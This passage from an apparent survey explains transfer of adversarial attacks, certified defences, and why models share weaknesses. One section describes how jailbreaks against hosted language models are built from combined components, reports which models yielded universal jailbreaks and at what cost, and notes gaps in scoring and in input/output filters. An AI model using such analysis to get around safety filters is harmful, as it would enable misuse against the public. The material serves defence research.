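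Researchers have since reduced several of these drawbacks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image, because no single level works well at both small and large radii. The guarantee holds only within the smaller of the two models' radii. The paper reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation per prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a mathematical approximation. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast.

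Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. If a network's output can never change by more than $K$ times the change in its input, $K$ is a Lipschitz bound. For a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a score $f(x)$, the guaranteed radius is $|f(x)|/K$. With a score of 0.8 and $K = 1$, no change smaller than 0.8 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing's is only highly probable, and that it takes a single run of the network.

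The layers' bounds multiply, so twenty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a total of about 3,300, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. The layers therefore have to preserve distances almost exactly, and for years this kept such networks small, mostly at 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a more efficient way to train with weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their inputs. It scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. This is progress, but the certified distances are still far below those of most transfer attacks.

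Distance is also an imperfect measure of what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes how it looks but can put it far from the original in pixel distance. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes smoothing's guarantees as covering only additive changes.

Text makes this problem worse. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise isn't well defined for tokens. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts that tracks meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word changes.

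Some defences smooth text by changing random characters instead. SmoothLLM runs a language model on several altered copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once some number $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because real attacks gradually become less successful as more characters change. It assumes only that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and estimates that probability from known attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences as a family theoretically and presents a method that works on closed models.

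The SmoothLLM guarantees are weaker than those for images because they depend on how attacks react to altered characters, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images assumes nothing about the attack except its size. A jailbreak that relies on the meaning of a request could survive many spelling changes.

### Training against the attacks that are easy to make

PubDef offers no such guarantee and defends only against attacks built on public models. Such an attacker has a limited number of models and algorithms to choose from, so Sitawarin and colleagues could treat defence as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an algorithm, the defender picks a model, and the defender's payoff is the accuracy of its model.

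Sitawarin and colleagues began with four public models and a single attack algorithm. The defender trained one model against each of the four resulting attacks and chose among the trained models at random, using the best possible probabilities. If both sides played optimally, the defender's average accuracy was 73.0%. Training one model on a mixture of all four attacks gave accuracies between 90.4% and 96.3%. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the game when the defender can choose any weights, so the researchers used rules of thumb.

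PubDef's most important rule is to choose surrogates by how they were trained, which mattered more than their architecture. It sorts public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, adversarial training with an overall-distance limit, and training to withstand corrupted images. PubDef then trains against one model from each group, replacing it if another in the group does more damage. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the overall-distance group lowered accuracy under the worst attack by 28.5 percentage points, and leaving out the corruption group lowered it by 31.7. Training against all 24 models raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount.

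The finished CIFAR-10 model classified 88.6% of images correctly under the worst of the 264 attacks, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier defence. Its accuracy without attack was 96.1%, almost the same as an undefended model's 96.3%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder because it has 100 classes, PubDef reached 50.8% under attack, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier defence. On ImageNet, the worst attack that PubDef had not trained on lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points more than the worst attack it had trained on.

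PubDef is much less secure outside its intended setting. When an attacker could query the CIFAR-10 model 1,000 times, accuracy fell to 8.8%. Adding a little random noise to every input raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly better than the best adversarially trained model with the same noise, but lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs to 88.9%. Attacks built on four public models at once did no better than the best attack built on one. This was a mild test, because Liu and colleagues' gains came from using many more models and methods designed to find directions those models share.

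On CIFAR-10, training against a single well-chosen public model was enough to keep accuracy above 55% under the worst attack, which suggests that attacks from different models have something in common. *MAPE* (2026) takes a related approach by training a separate model to remove perturbations made with several surrogates. This model can then protect other classifiers without retraining.

### Safeguards placed around a language model

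The company hosting a language model can do more than train it to refuse. One classifier can check each request before the model answers, and another can check each answer before the user sees it. Other monitors can read the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Checking the answer helps because, even if someone disguises a harmful request, an answer they can use must still contain the harmful information in some form.

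The value of extra layers depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do, as with a single filter. Shared weaknesses can therefore undermine a layered defence too, but a developer can measure how often the filters fail together without knowing why.

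In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested how well such systems resist jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on four leading hosted models, using up to 360 harmful requests across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Two rounds of screening removed weak combinations. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all the requests in one area.

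The cost figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than 14,000 |
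| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than 14,000 |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also showed no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that closing the gap does not require "a scientific breakthrough", because the necessary defences are public and other companies already use them. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had long been pessimistic about defending against misuse, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that he has recently become less so.

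This is the best evidence for the opposing view, because the developers of the two strongest systems made these attacks much harder by combining and refining known methods. But the test measured each system as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from the effect of the model's own training, which might have changed something closer to the cause.

A result of zero also doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists. The automatic scoring missed 23.6% of the successes that human judges identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold.

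Newer models still fail occasionally. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking the safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent. They aren't, and a company may ban the user long before the fiftieth, so monitoring matters as much as the success rate per attempt.

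### The attackers each defence leaves out

A certificate for images doesn't cover attacks that make changes larger than its radius, or changes that pixel distance measures badly. Within that radius, it refutes the stronger conclusion of the argument from shared causes, because no future attack can overturn the proof and the proof doesn't need a theory of transfer. It doesn't contradict the weaker conclusion, about single-model defences, because a certificate doesn't rely on tests against particular attacks.

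PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who obtain the weights or train a good private surrogate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows why the second exclusion matters. It tested a different defence, which retrains the public version of a model so that its gradients no longer match those of the deployed version. This made transfer attacks less effective when the attacker used only the public version, but the paper concludes that a resourceful attacker could probably get past the defence by training more surrogates. PubDef also supports the weaker conclusion, because it trains on attacks generated from other models, as ensemble adversarial training did. It is a counterexample to the stronger conclusion only while attackers cannot build their own surrogates.

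The safeguards in FAR.AI's test don't stop attackers who can run the model themselves, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the filters out. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust systems. A price of 14,000 dollars may stop a lone amateur, but it is little money for a government or an organised group. These safeguards add protection outside the model, so they, like PubDef, do not refute the weaker conclusion.

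Whether they refute the stronger claim depends on what "lasting" means. If protection must hold without further work, a July test of fixed attacks can't establish it. If regular maintenance is acceptable, as it is in most computer security, the two systems that resisted the attacks are good evidence that developers can protect a hosted model without a theory of transfer. FAR.AI wants other companies to adopt the same published methods, which would make the weakest systems harder to attack. But if Wang and colleagues' finding that similar defences leave similar weaknesses also applies to language-model safeguards, an attack that got past one company's filters might get past many others.

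## The view that models share nearly linear responses

None of these defences explains why models share weaknesses. The oldest detailed explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that neural networks respond to small changes in their inputs much as a simple weighted sum would. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of possible images, but Goodfellow and colleagues objected that nothing would make separately trained networks develop the same pockets.

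### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so if there are $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score moves by

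$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\,|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ = 3,072. With $m$ = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack changes the score by about 0.96, with an average contribution of about 0.0003 per input. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and for weights of equal size the change would have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. The deliberate change is 55 times as large, so a model can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

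No attack within the same budget does more damage to a linear model than the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε set to 0.25 of the pixel range.

Against a neural network, the attacker uses the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method. This works well if the network responds almost linearly across the whole perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to respond this way because engineers build them from components that behave very linearly and are therefore easier to train. When they moved one handwritten 4 along the attack direction, the network's scores followed a few nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

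### From one linear model to another

Now suppose that a second linear model has weights of the same size, and that their signs match the first model's on a share $p$ of the inputs. The perturbation raises the second model's score through those inputs and lowers it through the rest, so the score moves by

$$\varepsilon m n\,p - \varepsilon m n\,(1-p) = \varepsilon m n\,(2p-1)$$

With 60% agreement, the second model's score moves by about 0.19. This is a fifth of the change in the first model, but eleven times the standard deviation of the change that random signs would produce. That multiple grows with the number of inputs, so for an image with 150,528 values, the same 60% agreement would move the score by 78 standard deviations.

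Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the signs agree because neural networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of that data, since otherwise it couldn't generalise. If this is right, models that misclassify the same input should also give the same wrong answer.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this view on MNIST digits. It builds attacks on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and gives the altered digits to two simpler models. The first is a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities. The second is a radial-basis network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near particular stored points. When the maxout network was wrong, the softmax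 classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the models made different numbers of mistakes. When both models in the comparison were wrong, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's answer 84.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 54.3%.

The higher figure for the softmax classifier supports the linear account, but the radial-basis network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would produce a match only 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the radial-basis network is partly linear, since it also matched the softmax classifier's wrong answers 53.6% of the time. Some digits may instead look alike, so any reasonable classifier would confuse the same pairs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged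 that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the argument to any model whose loss is roughly linear near the input. If the budget limits the overall ($\ell_2$) distance, the best attack on the surrogate moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

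$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{target}}\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the white-box damage that remains when the attacker has only the surrogate. If ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The two linear models that agree on 60% of signs have a cosine of 0.2.

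Demontis and colleagues identified three influences on transfer:

- **The size of the target's gradient.** When the target's loss is steep, even a poorly aligned perturbation can do a lot of damage.
- **The alignment of the two gradients**, measured by $\cos\theta$.
- **The variability of the surrogate's loss** when someone retrains the surrogate on a different sample of similar data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a peak that exists only in that particular surrogate.

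The experiments tested these ideas on the task of telling handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from a different 5,900. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each type had a more complex version and a simpler one, which usually differed in regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions.

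Among the models with gradients, simpler targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack than complex targets of the same type. Simpler models were also better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had higher ratios of transfer error to white-box error, as the formula predicts. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, although the attacker could only add features to an app, up to a limit of 30.

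The formula fits random forests less well. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output jumps at each threshold and is flat everywhere else. Attacks built on other models still fooled the forests with small perturbations in the digit task. One tree that Demontis and colleagues examined tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack flipped the tree's answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel is likely to cross a threshold like this one, regardless of the target's gradient.

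Later results on ImageNet suggest that the best surrogate balances stability against alignment. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured transfer from ResNet-50 surrogates to a vision transformer, Swin-B, at a budget of 16/255. The surrogates differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their adversarial training:

| Training budget | Attack success on Swin-B (%) |
|---|---|
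| None (ordinary training) | 41.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 |

A little adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, but a lot of it removed nearly all the benefit. Jiang and Chen cite a 2024 explanation that stronger adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's. They measured the smoothing by comparing a model's gradients before and after adding tiny random noise to an image. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.98 for an adversarially trained one.

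### How many attack directions two models share

Many directions can have a positive cosine with the same gradient, so two models could share a whole family of attacks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates the size of this family by looking for perpendicular perturbations that each fool the model. Under a linear approximation, if every perturbation must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can be perpendicular to one another, because the squares of their cosines can't add up to more than 1. For α = 0.2, the limit is 25.

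In two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial perturbations that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random combinations of these perturbations, with the same overall size, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. The perturbations therefore spanned a continuous region, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. But the paper's main estimate of about 25 shared dimensions applies only to these networks. In a pair of convolutional networks, 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2.24 transferred. The perturbations were also large. Their overall size of 5 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of its range.

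Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the points where a model switches from one answer to another. Moving from a digit in the attack direction, they reached an ordinary network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. A second ordinary network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from that point, or 0.63 if the second network had undergone adversarial training. An attack of size 5 easily covers both distances, so it crosses the first boundary and usually the second. They concluded that the adversarial training of the time had worked mainly through gradient masking and had barely moved the boundary.

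Some of this similarity comes directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s in MNIST and all the 7s, then shifted each digit along the difference between the two averages, towards the other class. This attack needs no surrogate. At a size of 4, people could still read the digits easily, but every model became much less accurate:

| Model | Accuracy on original digits (%) | Accuracy on shifted digits (%) |
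|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

They proved that the shift transfers to a model if two conditions hold. The model's final weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in its internal feature space, and its features must largely preserve the shift. On this task, every linear or quadratic model that broke the first condition was inaccurate. Any two accurate models of these types therefore share a weakness, however they were trained. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition, and it resisted the shift best.

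Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset in which transfer fails. They let pixels take negative values and altered two central pixels in each image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart perfectly. Before the alteration, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, the usual gradient attack still fooled the linear model, and tampering with the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Two accurate models can therefore each be easy to attack without sharing a weakness, at least on artificial data.

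### Why linearity alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the change $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but the score of an ordinary image can grow just as fast, which the original calculation leaves out. In the example above, a change of 0.96 matters if typical scores are around 1 and hardly matters if they are around 100. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. A linear classifier needed almost the same change per pixel to misread 99% of the digits at either size. This shows that extra resolution is harmless, but it doesn't show that extra independent inputs would be, because the enlarged images mostly repeat the information in the small ones.

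Their second objection is that a linear problem can have no adversarial examples. In their example, the left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images gives almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the answer. The images have 10,000 pixels, so neither linearity nor a large number of inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples.

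Tanay and Griffin argued that how easily a model can be attacked depends on the angle of its boundary. If data vary a lot from left to right, where the classes differ, and hardly at all up and down, an upright boundary separates the classes well. A boundary tilted until it is almost flat separates them nearly as well, because few points lie far enough up or down to change sides. But the tilted boundary passes very close to the data. In their example, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data, but a point that was 0.99 units from the boundary can end up 0.16 units away, so a much smaller push in the right direction changes the model's answer.

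Tilting more easily explains why adversarial examples exist than why they transfer. Tanay and Griffin found that the strongest adversarial examples appeared when a classifier overfitted its training data. If every model tilted in its own accidental direction, an attack on one would have little effect on another. Transfer would require the models to tilt the same way, perhaps because a direction in which the data vary little still helps to predict the label.

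Another objection is that neural networks aren't linear over the distances that attacks cover. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for finding every region that a straight line passes through, and applies it to lines from images to their adversarial versions. These lines crossed many borders, so the images and their adversarial versions didn't lie in the same linear region. On one of the two image sets, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction in an ordinary network.

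Crossing from one region to another would matter little if all the regions had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error above 250% and concluded that the linear account's basic assumption is false.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested seven modern image encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation. They measured the smallest change to the image at which the representation differs from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. For random directions, the median ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 of one colour step, depending on the encoder. An attack budget of 8/255, or eight colour steps, is at least 25 times as large. The linear prediction failed even earlier in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive,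 and the real response there was smaller than predicted. The study did not measure wrong answers or transfer, but its results rule out a literal reading of $\varepsilon m n$ at normal attack sizes.

Tramèr and colleagues had already found a sign that a surrogate's exact linearity isn't enough to make attacks transfer. In one experiment, they searched for adversarial examples only within the region around each digit where the surrogate is exactly linear. They found them for 93% of the digits, so linear behaviour was enough to fool the surrogate. But only 17% of these attacks transferred, compared with 95% for an ordinary gradient attack. The confined search can produce smaller changes that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary, which may explain part of the difference.

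Robust networks are also more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance in networks trained to resist attacks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) likewise links fewer regions to greater robustness, and describes networks whose output is nearly constant around the training data. These findings are compatible with the formula $\varepsilon m n$, because a linear response with a very shallow slope is harmless, but they make "too linear" a poor description of the weakness. Some researchers still equate linearity with vulnerability. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on data that models can't usefully learn from, takes a larger drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as evidence that a network is more linear. By that measure, robust networks would be less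 linear than ordinary ones.

A weaker version of the linear account survives these results. The exact change in the target's loss is the sum of its slopes along the whole path from the original image to the altered one:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla L(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

The gradient can change greatly between the original image and the perturbed one, as long as it keeps pointing partly in the direction of δ. An attack can therefore transfer between two very non-linear models if both losses tend to rise in the same direction. This version is harder to refute but predicts less, because the gradient at the original image no longer determines the outcome.

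### Whether aligned gradients are a cause

When the loss is roughly linear, gradient alignment and transfer are algebraically related, so a correlation between them mainly confirms that the linear approximation works. It doesn't explain why different models have aligned gradients.

Still, gradient alignment affects how well attacks transfer. The malware defence described earlier weakened transfer attacks by making the public and deployed models' gradients less alike. A developer could use this defence without knowing why the gradients had matched.

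But alignment at the original image can't fully explain transfer. Jiang and Chen studied a common attack technique that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the technique raised average transfer from 44.0% to 58.6%, but with an adversarially trained one, it lowered transfer from 76.0% to 65.7%. Yet for adversarially trained surrogates, it barely affected how well gradient signs agreed at the original image. Average agreement fell by 0.0004, and the change was clearly different from zero in only 2 of 9 model pairs. The attack takes ten steps, and most of them start from an image it has already altered.

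Transfer between the same two models can also vary with the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the combination of surrogate and target. Sharing an underlying network mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The paper didn't measure gradients, but its results suggest that different attacks exploit different similarities.

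Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on similar boundaries. They note that attacks can transfer even from an inaccurate surrogate, whose boundary must differ from the target's. In their theory, natural images lie on a thin surface within the much larger space of possible images. A classifier's score is the product of two parts. One part distinguishes the classes, and the other depends only on the distance $d$ from the surface:

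$$f(x) = f_b(x)\cdot\frac{r-d}{r+d}$$

The second part equals 1 on the surface, where $d$ is 0, and becomes negative beyond a distance $r$, which reverses the answer. With $r$ = 0.10 and $d$ = 0.15, it equals −0.2, so a class score of 0.8 becomes −0.16. Two models with the same second part will reverse their answers in the same places, even if one has learned the classes badly. The theory also suggests why transfer attacks often fail. Where the surface curves back on itself, an attacker who moves away from one part of it may approach another and never get far enough away to reverse the answer.

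The theorem on inaccurate surrogates assumes that both models have learned exactly the same second part, which is close to assuming the similarity that needs explaining. When Chen and Liu replaced their idealised classifiers with approximations built from ordinary network components, they could prove only that the attack limits the target's confidence in its original answer, not that it changes the answer.

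The best evidence about what aligns the gradients comes from two experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, which suggest that the cause is the information models learn from their training data. In the first, very different models shared a weakness to shifts along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. In the second, adding information about the label that only one kind of model could use removed the shared weakness. The average difference between classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the convolutional network still classified 76% of the shifted digits correctly, and attacks on photographs usually look like noise rather than a faint image of another class. Non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change, would fit both observations.

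## The view that models rely on the same fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks work because classifiers learn from patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. If this is right, a photograph of a dog that an attacker has altered so that a model labels it "cat" contains real evidence for "cat" that people don't notice. A second model trained on similar photographs has probably learned to use the same evidence, so the attack fools it too.

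### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

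In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unmodified inputs but not under attack. Suppose a score for pointed ears has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1. Its usefulness stays at 0.7 or above. If a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its usefulness can fall to −0.2, which means the texture points to the wrong class.

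Ordinary training reinforces any feature that lowers the model's error, so it doesn't favor the ears over fragile features. Adversarial training does, because it measures error on attacked inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case that helps explain why separate models would learn the same fragile features. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the best classifier is linear. If the directions are independent, it weights each one by $\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of a class and $\sigma$ is the spread of the points. Suppose one direction has $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and another has $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. The second separates the classes far more reliably because its spread is much smaller relative to the distance between them. The weights are 4 and 1,000, so a typical point scores 4 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 104, and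 a shift of only 0.11 towards the other class in the second direction changes the predicted class.

These weights depend only on the data, so two models trained on separate samples will learn nearly the same ones. The result resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate rather than being a product of overfitting.

### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

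To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10 and then train a network in the ordinary way. Nobody can edit these features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 to resist changes of up to 0.5 in overall distance.
2. For each training image, say of a horse, they recorded the network's representation at its second-to-last layer.
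3. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its representation closely matched the horse's.
4. They labelled the result "horse" and trained a new network on all the rebuilt images, without any attacks.

The random starting image matters because whatever remains of it has no connection with the label. Ideally, only the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. As a control, they rebuilt the images again with an ordinary network as the filter. These are the accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent:

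| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no standard part of training, such as a particular architecture or optimiser, produces the weakness regardless of the data. But the new network was still much less robust than the one used as the filter, partly because rebuilt images differ from natural ones. In one version of the experiment, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on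 natural ones.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment instead left a network only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label, then used a targeted attack to alter the image until an ordinary network gave it that label too. The attack could move the image by at most 0.5 in overall distance, which is about 2.3 colour steps per value if it changes all 3,072 values equally. In one version they drew the new labels at random. In the other they shifted every label to the next class in the list, so every image labelled "cat" showed a bird.

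They then trained a new network on the altered images with their new labels and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

A person who learned from the shifted set would call every bird a cat and get almost every test photograph wrong. The new network trained on no pictures of cats labelled "cat", yet it recognised many real cats. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations. If the perturbations had exploited only the first network's accidental quirks, the new network would have learned patterns that are useless for classifying natural photographs, and its accuracy would have stayed near chance. The experiment therefore shows that accidents of one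 network, including the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin emphasised, can't be the full explanation.

To test how much the new network had learned from what people can see, Ilyas and colleagues shifted the labels of the test photographs in the same way. The network's predictions matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels. When they rebuilt the training set with attacks on an adversarially trained network, the pattern reversed, and the new network's predictions matched 5.8% of the original labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. This was presumably because those attacks contained few useful non-robust features.

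Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the random-label version has a loophole, because small perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can nudge it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, and the nudge gives it an average usefulness of 0.1. With reversed labels, the nudge only raises its average usefulness from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points away from the new label.

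To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on normal test images was 23.5% after training on the random labels, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is Ilyas and colleagues' ImageNet result, and their CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. The leak may therefore explain a larger share of the random-label result than it would out of 88%. Goh found no leak in the shifted-label set, so its lower total of 43.7% is better evidence.

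Eric Wallace raised another possibility in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, part of the same 2019 discussion. The new network might be copying the old one, since a model can learn much from another model's answers even when they are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is what they had already hypothesized, and copying useless features would not produce a useful classifier.

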